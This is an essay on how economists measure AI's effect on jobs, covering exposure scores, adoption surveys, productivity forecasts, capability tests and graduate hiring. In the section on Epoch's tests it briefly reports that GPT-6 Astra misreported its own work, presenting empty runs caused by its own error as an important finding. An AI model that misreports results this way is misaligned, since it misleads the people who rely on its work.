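Switching to a newer AI model may not make exposure scores more reliable, because newer models disagree with each other. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same tasks and rating instructions. The highest average exposure any model gave was 3.6 times the lowest, and some models agreed on as few as 57 percent of ratings.

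Yin reports in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) that the share of occupations with high exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent, depending on which AI model rated them. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, for example, GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent.

The choice of model also changed the employment results. With some models' ratings, US counties with more exposed jobs had statistically significant employment losses. With others, the estimate was positive but too small to distinguish from zero. Yin's article describes this as a switch from losses to gains, which slightly overstates a change from a significant loss to no detectable effect.

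Some of the difference between the models' ratings probably reflects real improvement in AI, since GPT-5 rated tasks about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. But Gemini 2.5, also much newer than GPT-4, rated the smallest share of occupations as highly exposed of all four models. The models also seem to interpret the question differently. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, apparently because it rated AI as able to manage people, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low ratings.

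Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* calls the whole approach "circular" because it uses the technology being studied as the measuring instrument. The paper advises economists to publish results using several models' ratings. If the results agree, the finding probably reflects the labour market, and if they don't, it may only reflect the model.

### Scores from actual use

Economists can also look at how people use AI instead of relying on models' ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if it was rated feasible in the 2023 scores and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use that only helps a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

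Claude's coverage of tasks is much lower than the 2023 scores. In computer and mathematical jobs, the scores suggest that AI could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no coverage. Microsoft researchers have built a similar measure from conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

AI may be able to do a task even if people rarely use it for that. Anthropic had never seen Claude authorise a prescription refill, for example, though the company agreed that a language model could speed this up. A law firm may also use specialised legal software that doesn't appear in Anthropic's or Microsoft's data.

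The bigger problem is that the people who use these products don't represent the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical workers are 3.4 percent of US employment but account for 32 percent of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent of those through its business channel. Food preparation workers are 8.8 percent of employment and account for 0.7 percent of conversations. A score built from these conversations measures both how useful AI is for an occupation and how many of its members have signed up.

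To test how much the choice of conversations matters, Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's measure ten times, using conversations from different dates, from Claude's consumer and business channels, and from Copilot, while keeping everything else the same. The estimated link between exposure and employment varied in size by a factor of 1.9, and replacing consumer conversations with business ones reversed its direction.

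Yin and Ogut then corrected for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's score by how over-represented it was among them. For computer workers on consumer Claude, that factor is about nine. The link with employment shrank by 93 percent for Claude and became indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, it shrank by 42 percent and remained significant. This correction may go too far. Programmers are probably over-represented partly because AI does more for them than for cooks, and dividing by nine would remove some of that real difference. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the corrected and uncorrected results as the two ends of a range, assuming that differences in which tasks users bring to AI push in the same direction.

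The choice of ranking could affect budgets. In one example of a $10 billion retraining fund, a ranking based on conversations would send 39 percent of the money to occupations that a corrected ranking doesn't identify as exposed to AI.

A third source is job advertisements. Lichtenberg describes a measure that scans them for mentions of AI skills, so an advertisement for a paralegal who can use AI drafting tools would raise the score for paralegals. This shows where employers want AI skills, whichever AI product they use. But a firm that stops hiring paralegals because of AI places no advertisement, so the measure can miss the jobs that economists worry about most.

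### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

Even if economists agreed on which tasks AI can do, they would still have to decide how to count them. Eloundou and colleagues gave half weight to tasks that AI can do only with extra software. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a November 2026 paper by three MIT researchers, tested how much this choice matters.

Researchers had seven openly available models rate 18,796 tasks, after giving them recent news and research about each task. They told the models to assume a present-day agent that can browse the web and use office software with the worker's login. The models also had to split each task into parts and base the rating on whichever part takes up most of the time. The researchers then weighted the seven models so that their combined ratings matched actual use of Claude as closely as possible.

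In our example, such an agent could research past decisions on the web and file papers on the court's website. This would raise the paralegal's score from 0.375 to 0.625, using the same weights. In the MIT index, the score for real paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and that for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05.

The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, depending on the credit for tasks that need extra software.

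| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Workers above 0.5, 2023 scores | Workers above 0.5, MIT index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

With the same 2023 scores, the exposed group can be about one worker in 24 or more than half the workforce, depending on how tasks that need extra software are counted. The MIT index is less sensitive to this choice because its models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the "needs extra software" group, compared with 41 percent in the 2023 scores.

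The MIT researchers argue that no evidence can settle how much credit to give, because that depends on the purpose of the score. They seem right about the credit. A government planning for next year might reasonably count only what works today, while one planning a ten-year training programme should count software that companies are likely to build. But whether the software exists is a question of fact, and economists could check it every few months. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the same researchers wrote that the validity of exposure scores "decays rapidly" and that economists should retest them regularly.

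The measures disagree most about the jobs that people most often call at risk. In a July 2026 post, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures, including the ones based on Claude and Copilot. The measures of what AI could do gave higher scores than the measures of what people use it for. A second Apollo post a week later reported that the measures agree about hairdressers and dancers but "disagree wildly" about tax preparers, telemarketers and mathematicians.

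Slok attributes the disagreement to these jobs combining tasks AI can do with others that are hard to automate. The measures may also differ more for these jobs partly because their scores have more room to vary. Every method gives a dancer a score near zero, but a telemarketer's score can be anywhere between the share of tasks AI could do and the much smaller share it does now. Slok is still right about the practical problem, because a retraining programme would start with the occupations at the top of the list, where the measures differ most.

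### Do the scores predict anything?

The best defence of the 2023 scores is that they predicted quite well how people would use AI. About 97 percent of the Claude use that Anthropic observed was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated feasible. GPT-4 rated only about 55 percent of all tasks feasible, so the match is much better than chance. Tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up were under 14 percent of the total but accounted for 68 percent of use. Of the four models that Yin compared, GPT-4 also gave the ratings closest to actual use, though the newer models' ratings may reflect what people will do in 2028.

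The scores are much worse at predicting which of the feasible tasks people will bring to AI. The MIT researchers found that, given one feasible task that people use Claude for and one that they don't, the 2023 score ranks the first higher only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Their own index does so 64 percent of the time. The scores are therefore better at identifying where AI won't matter soon than where it will.

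There is less evidence that the scores predict changes in employment. Anthropic found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year growth forecast for an occupation was 0.6 points lower for every ten percentage points of observed exposure. There was no such link with the 2023 scores alone. This result compares one prediction with another. Yin and Ogut also found that correcting for who uses Claude shrinks the link by almost half. Dominski and Lee (2025) re-rated tasks for each of five stages of AI, up to agents, and found that employment and working hours had fallen in the more exposed occupations since early 2023.

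Lund and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that combined five sets of scores. No single score predicted an occupation's risk of unemployment well, but the combination explained about 30 percent of the differences between occupations. Adding scores nearly always improves the fit to past data, so it is more telling that the combination still improved the prediction after the researchers allowed for education, skills and region.

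Few of the critics want to abandon the scores. Yin thinks they are useful for seeing where AI is advancing fastest, if economists publish a range instead of a single number. Equitable Growth considers them useful for research but not enough to guide policy. That seems fair, since a researcher can repeat an analysis with five scores and publish all the results, but a government has to decide who gets the money.

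### Counting the firms that use AI

Economists would need exposure scores less if they knew who uses AI. Finding out is harder than it sounds, as these recent figures show:

| What the figure counts | Period | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | September to October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses that paid for AI | September 2026 | More than half | St. Louis Fed |
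| Firms in four countries whose executives say they use AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

The Census Bureau's survey, which produced the lowest figure, is the most representative of American businesses. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In an article on the survey, Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, doubts that a firm that needs AI to make what it sells "uses" AI in the same sense as one that uses it only to answer customers' questions. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions" instead.

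The rate jumped from about 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in November. Some of that increase may be real growth, but most of it probably comes from the new wording. In manufacturing, reported use more than doubled, presumably because many factories use AI in the office but not on the production line. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate at between 17 and 20 percent from December to May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, put it at 24.6 percent by early October. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) showed a recent average of 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees.

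The survey also has a low response rate. The bureau asks 200,000 businesses at a time, and about 20,000 reply, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note. About a tenth of those that reply say they don't know whether the business uses AI. The published rate of AI use is too high if businesses that don't use AI are less likely to reply than those that do, and too low if they are more likely to.

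Firm size explains much of the gap between the surveys. Suppose a town has 99 firms of five people and one firm of 505. Only the big firm uses AI, and a fifth of its staff use it. Accurate surveys of this town would give different results. A survey of firms would find that 1 percent use AI, one weighted by employees would find that about half of workers are at a firm that uses it, and a survey of workers would find that 10 percent use it themselves.

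Firm size explains only part of the gap. Using Census Bureau data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting by employees raises the rate of AI use from 18 to 32 percent, still far below 78 percent. The 78 percent figure comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which asks about seven kinds of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Firms that use AI may not use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that the executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

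Spending records don't depend on how a survey words its questions or what respondents remember. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, roughly twice the Census Bureau's rate. The data appear to come from Ramp, a company that handles other companies' payments. If so, they cover only Ramp's customers, who are probably quicker than most to adopt new software. Spending records also leave out free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

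The Census Bureau is the best source for the share of all businesses that use AI, and spending records can reveal sudden changes sooner. But neither source measures how much of the work AI does, which economists need to know to study jobs.

### AI agents and whole projects

Even with better ratings, exposure scores would be limited because they measure how much time a person could save on one task at a time, while AI companies increasingly sell agents that carry out whole projects.

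A task gets the top rating once AI halves the time it takes, so larger time savings don't raise the score. Our paralegal's score is 0.375 whether AI halves the time for research and drafting, so that a case takes 16 hours, or does all the research and drafting by itself, so that a case takes 12 hours. The score doesn't show whether AI is an assistant or a replacement, which is the difference that matters most to the paralegal.

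Like the task model, scores also leave out how tasks fit together. In a paralegal's work, someone has to decide which research belongs in the draft, notice that a date is wrong and chase the client for a missing document. O*NET lists few of these steps, which Lund and colleagues call the "connective tissue" between tasks. If an AI tool does the research and drafting but a paralegal has to check each piece and pass it on, she remains essential. If an agent can do the whole sequence, the firm may need her only to meet clients and organise exhibits. Anthropic's report cites a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which AI may not affect employment until it reaches every task in a job. If they are right, a rise in the score from 0.4 to 0.8 might have little effect on employment, while a rise from 0.8 to 1 would have a large one.

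The MIT researchers asked raters to imagine an agent, but this helps only partly because their models still rated each task separately. The researchers also used O*NET's task list, which is slow to include new work such as supervising agents, though the government has added and dropped some tasks since 2023.

The alternative is to give agents real projects and see whether they finish them. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe, does this with paid work that people had done remotely. At its release in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date, but researchers can rerun the projects with every new model. The test covers only work that people can do at a computer, and it can't show whether a client would trust an agent with the job. But it would show economists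 when agents begin to finish whole projects, which a list of tasks rated in 2023 cannot do.

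## Whether forecasts and experiments keep up with current AI

Economists rarely redo a forecast or a workplace experiment when a new model comes out, and some of their best-known results still rest on AI from 2023 or earlier.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated as an NBER working paper in May 2024, contains the best-known low forecast of how much AI will raise productivity within ten years. The forecast starts from Hulten's theorem. When one activity gets cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by that activity's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage saving. If printing makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

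Acemoglu therefore had to estimate what share of the economy's tasks AI would take over and how much it would cut their cost. He calculated from the 2023 exposure scores that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighting each occupation by its economic size.

Acemoglu didn't expect firms to automate all the exposed tasks, because AI can cost more than it saves. He relied on a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. In one of its examples, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A vision system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Thompson's group estimated that automation would pay off for 23 percent of the wages that go to work computer vision could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to all the exposed tasks, which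 left 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks (0.199 × 0.23).

He estimated the saving from two experiments, one on professional writing and one in a call centre, which found gains of 40 and 14 percent. The average gain, 27 percent, is a saving on labour, which makes up a little over half the cost, so the saving on the total cost of these tasks is 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear standard of success. He expected AI to save much less on harder tasks, such as deciding what to do about a patient's persistent cough.

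The table keeps his formula and changes the inputs. The 55 percent is the share of tasks that GPT-4 rated feasible in the 2023 scores, and the 80 and 40 percent are invented.

| Tasks AI can do | Share worth automating | Saving on total cost | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% (Acemoglu) | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 55% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| 55% | 80% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| 55% | 80% | 40% | 17.6% |

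A larger task share nearly triples the gain but still leaves it small. The gain only becomes large if firms also find most of those tasks worth automating and save much more on each. In the last row AI saves three-quarters of the labour cost and adds about 1.6 points a year to growth, close to Goldman Sachs's median estimate. (Hulten's theorem is only accurate for small changes, so the last row is a rough guide.)

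The 23 percent looks like the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. The bakery would have to pay for its own vision system, while a law firm can subscribe to an existing general model.

### Diffusion or better AI?

Cunningham's complaint that most academic forecasts assume AI won't improve applies to this calculation. Acemoglu allows ten years for firms to adopt AI, but he holds what AI can do, and how much it saves, at roughly 2023 levels. He also leaves out gains from AI making scientific discoveries, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years.

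Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds an adoption timeline, based on how earlier technologies spread, to Acemoglu's framework. The University of Pennsylvania forecasters expect AI to raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. They expect the boost to annual growth to be strongest in the early 2030s and then almost disappear as firms finish adopting AI for the tasks it can do. If AI kept learning new tasks, the boost could last much longer.

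The group warns that its data are limited and that developments in AI could change the estimates significantly. The forecast could still influence budgets. In very preliminary work, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI could reduce US government deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, a figure that depends on the same assumptions.

Economists who defend such forecasts reply that better AI wouldn't change them much, because physical work and other bottlenecks would still limit output. Suppose, as a made-up example, that work on computers makes up 30 percent of the economy's costs, and AI learns to do all of it for free. The other 70 percent costs as much as before, so the same money buys at most 1.43 times as much output (1 divided by 0.7). Further improvement in AI's computer work wouldn't raise that limit.

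A 43 percent gain spread over ten years comes to about 3.6 percent a year. This is far below the 30 percent some forecasters expect, so bottlenecks are a good argument against the most extreme predictions. But the gain is also about 65 times Acemoglu's, and bottlenecks can't explain why his figure is so low. It is low because he expects firms to automate few tasks and save little on each, and both depend partly on how good AI is.

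Slow adoption is a better defence of Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, which ends around 2034. If firms take decades to reorganise, the forecast could be about right even if AI improves quickly. But it would then be right because firms were slow to adopt AI, which would tell a government little about what to expect in 2044.

### Wages if AI keeps improving

Some recent models do let AI improve. Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and AI can do higher-ranked tasks as computing power grows. Wages rise at first, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. They collapse when too few tasks are left for people, possibly before AI can do everything. If there are always enough harder tasks that AI can't yet do, wages can keep rising.

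In the law firm example, each case needed 20 hours of paralegal time at $30 an hour, which cost the firm $600. If AI does everything except organise the exhibits, each case needs four hours, and the firm could pay $100 an hour and still save money. It would pay that much only if few people could organise exhibits, since otherwise competition would keep the pay down. If a robot then learns to organise exhibits for $2 an hour, the paralegals lose their advantage. An economist who saw their pay rise in 2027 couldn't tell from that alone whether it would keep rising.

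Restrepo's workshop paper *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) deals with the end of this process. He assumes that computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as playing in a string quartet at a wedding. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

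Wages can hold up even if labour's share of income becomes tiny. If pay stayed the same while the economy grew a hundredfold, labour's share would fall from about two-thirds to less than 1 percent, but no worker would be poorer. Computing power could also be expensive. If the chips that could replace a paralegal earned $60 an hour designing medicines, nobody would use them to draft documents, and she could keep her $30-an-hour job. Her job or pay would be at risk once there were enough chips for both uses.

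Restrepo's conclusions follow from his assumptions, and he doesn't say when computers will be able to do all valuable work. Korinek and Suh model the transition as well as the end state, but their results depend on how hard the hardest human tasks are for machines, which nobody knows. Both papers are useful mainly for showing which facts matter. Economists could start today to track how much computing power it takes to do a paralegal's job and what that computing power costs.

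### Experiments on outdated AI

The forecasts also depend on experiments, which are often out of date by the time economists use them. Here are three of the best known:

| People in the study | AI they used | When they used it | First published | In a journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5,200 call-centre agents | Assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 | Mostly from the winter of 2020–21 | April 2023 | *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025 |
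| 453 professionals with writing tasks | ChatGPT | Early 2023 | March 2023 | *Science*, July 2023 |
| 16 experienced programmers | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | – |

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. The firm introduced the assistant to different teams at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

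The article reached a leading journal about four years after most of the agents got the assistant. By then companies were selling AI that answered customers directly. In early 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month, though Klarna later resumed hiring people for some of this work. The study is still good evidence about assistants that help people. A tool that helps beginners most gives companies a reason to hire them, but only until the tool can do their job alone, and the study can't show what happens after that.

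Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's experiment on writing took months instead of years, partly because a natural science journal reviewed it. They gave half the participants ChatGPT for short pieces such as press releases, which cut writing time by 40 percent and improved quality. *Science* published the article in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model.

In a trial by METR, programmers brought real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR published the result within weeks, without waiting for a journal, but by then Anthropic had already released a newer generation of Claude.

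METR reported in February 2026 that when it tried to repeat the trial, many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the results became hard to trust. They suggested that AI was now speeding programmers up, but METR couldn't say by how much. Economists who wait for AI to spread may also struggle to get good evidence, because they could lose their comparison group once everyone relies on AI.

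These dates matter for Acemoglu's forecast because its 27 percent saving is the average of the call-centre and writing results. *Economic Policy* published his article in 2025, but one of those results describes AI from 2020 and the other describes AI from early 2023.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Current models are far ahead of the ones in those experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2.

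Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School and tried Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He finds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. His comparison with experts leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and he points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

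AI agents also operate ordinary software. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2 Astra, filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests these skills, it scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

Results on whole projects are lower but rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* updates the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. When the test was released, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent. The researchers also gave the new models better supporting software, so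 not all of the improvement comes from the models.

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. The company would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

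Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, and it presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart even though it had many of Epoch's charts to copy. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needs judgement.

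In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest. None met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score nearly the same on Epoch's own index. A law firm choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed the 17-point difference in this kind of work.

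Even 82 percent doesn't mean AI can do 82 percent of the job. Suppose our paralegal spends four hours drafting a document. If an AI draft takes her an hour to check and another to correct, she saves two hours, and the firm still needs someone who knows how to draft. If the drafts become good enough to send without checking, she saves all four. Going from 82 to 90 percent may therefore change little at the firm, while going from 95 to 100 could change a lot.

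Epoch's test provides limited evidence about jobs. It covers one small research organisation, which wrote the tasks and judged the results. Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the test drops each task that AI masters, models will always fail the ones that remain. No model met the standard, which is a useful warning against treating benchmarks as forecasts, but AI had already taken over a small part of Epoch's work.

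AI's ability to improve itself, which Becker thinks economists should study first, is also uneven. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning method as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing time and achieved at most 15 percent of the paper's improvement. This early test targeted a single paper, so the result could change quickly.

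### Shortening the lag

Economists could remeasure all three of Acemoglu's inputs. They could update the saving per task by repeating trials, and the share of tasks that AI can do by testing AI on real work. The share worth automating depends on prices, which firms would need to report.

METR has piloted a trial that would be easy to repeat. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours of their own working time for the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so the main reason programmers held back tasks in the earlier trial doesn't apply.

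The result comes from a pilot on one task, which was unusually easy to score because the measure was a program's running time. Even this trial was behind, since METR published it on 30 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2. But METR could run the same task again with the newer model, and economists could do something similar with paralegals. Every six months, they could give 60 paralegals the same case files, with last year's model for half and this year's for the other half, and have lawyers grade the results without knowing who used which. Such a trial would show how much each generation of AI adds, but not whether law firms hire fewer people, which takes longer to appear and needs employment data.

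Someone would also have to keep replacing the task, because a fixed one eventually becomes too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving and getting harder to measure. A task that is hard for a current model may take an expert days, and researchers have to pay experts to do it for comparison.

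Economists can relate the results of tests on real work to an occupation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, a 2025 test by OpenAI built on tasks from mostly digital jobs. One task is to write a report for a police chief on buying rifles. Judges usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to people's in software development, though not in every kind of work. Much newer models failed Epoch's test a year later. GDPval compares a finished piece of work with a person's, while Epoch checks whether it would accept the work without changes, which is probably closer to what an employer wants to know.

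Most occupations have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to the tasks in the government's O*NET database, and counted a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions resembled it. Only 924 of 18,797 tasks were covered, in 208 of 923 occupations. About 90 percent of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover lawyers' work heavily but include very little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations about equally. Clerical workers are also the group that Manning and Aguirre expect to adapt worst.

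Mercor sells expert-made data and tests to AI companies, so it benefits if people think there are too few benchmarks. It calls its results provisional and says its choice of 29 benchmarks lowers the coverage figure. It also left out benchmarks on which current models do very well, and those may cover some of the easier office tasks. A more complete list would raise the figure, but probably not enough to cover most occupations.

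Forecasters could then use these results in models that treat AI's abilities as a variable. Acemoglu's formula is simple enough for an economist to recalculate twice a year. A government would get a table like the one above, with a note on which row the latest trials and tests support, instead of a single figure from 2024. The forecast would still miss new tasks and changes in demand. Forecasters would also have to guess how fast AI will improve between updates, but other economists could see that guess and dispute it.

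The share of tasks worth automating would be the hardest figure to keep current. For a law firm, for example, it depends on the price of an AI agent, how much time staff spend checking its work, and what a mistake in a court filing costs. AI companies know the prices and some firms know the rest, but few of them publish what they know.

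## Evidence that AI is reducing graduate hiring

Employment records show what employers do with the AI they have now, so they go out of date more slowly than an experiment on one AI model. Since August 2025, several economists have used such records to argue that AI is already making it harder for young people to start a career. Their findings mostly agree. But they usually define beginners by age or job level, so the studies provide less evidence about graduates than the headlines suggest.

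### Why beginners might be hit first

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) suggests that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, and that young workers have mostly codified knowledge to offer. Codified knowledge is written down in sources such as manuals and textbooks, and AI systems learn from text. New employees usually get work that relies on it. A new paralegal, for example, looks up filing deadlines, summarises past decisions and puts drafts into the format the court requires. An experienced paralegal also has tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, such as which judge dislikes long filings and which client gets dates wrong.

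In the call-centre experiment, the AI assistant helped the least experienced agents most, which seems to conflict with this evidence. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use a version of the task model to show how both findings can be true. Suppose six of our law firm's ten paralegals are juniors who do the research, drafting and filing, and four are seniors who meet clients and organise exhibits. The firm still has 20 cases a week, and each task takes the same amount of time.

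An AI tool takes over the research, so the firm needs four juniors instead of six. The tool also halves drafting time, so the firm needs only three. Each junior gets more done, as in the call centre, but the firm has no more cases than before. The juniors' jobs could recover if the tool also made them good enough to take over a senior task. If they took over the exhibits, the firm would need five juniors and two seniors.

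Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for these shifts in job advertisements. At firms that had adopted AI, tasks AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs after 2023, with no similar change in advertisements for senior jobs. They found little sign of senior tasks moving to juniors.

Firms may also cut junior hiring because it is the easiest cut. Leaving a vacancy unfilled avoids redundancy pay and upsets no current employees, but it hurts people who need a first job.

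In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, rated every task in the O*NET database by how much it involves producing something, such as a draft, rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations that involve more producing have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and the pattern didn't change after 2022. Part of the decline in entry-level work may therefore have begun long before ChatGPT.

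### Who trains the seniors?

If AI does the beginners' tasks, fewer people will learn the job by doing them. In Gan's model, the number of experienced workers next year equals those who stay plus the juniors who started some years earlier and have learned the job.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 experienced paralegals. Each year 50 of them leave and 50 juniors who started five years earlier take their place. If law firms halved their junior hiring from 2023 on, the city would still have 1,000 experienced paralegals in 2027. The number would start to fall in 2028, reach about 800 by the late 2030s and eventually settle at 500. Once firms noticed the shortage, they would need five years to train replacements. The juniors they did hire might also learn less if AI did the tasks juniors used to practise on.

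A single firm has little reason to prevent a future shortage of experienced workers, because a junior it trains can leave for a competitor. Governments might therefore have to act before the shortage appears in any data. But Gan calls the prediction untested, and it can't be tested yet because people who started work in 2023 have only about three years' experience. The prediction also assumes that firms will still need experienced people to check AI's work in the 2030s. If AI learns to do the checking, or helps juniors learn faster, the shortage may never matter much.

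### "Canaries in the Coal Mine"

The best-known evidence that beginners are losing out comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, first published in August 2025. The title compares young workers, who may be the first to feel AI's effects, to the canaries that miners took underground because the birds reacted to poisonous gas before people did.

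The data come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which handles pay for more than 25 million workers. The economists kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, which left 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey, by comparison, reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages. ADP's researchers had already matched its roughly 7,000 standard job titles to occupations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors sorted the occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores.

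By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, while the number of older developers had grown. Customer service showed a similar pattern. Among health aides, by contrast, who do mostly physical work, the youngest group grew faster than the older ones.

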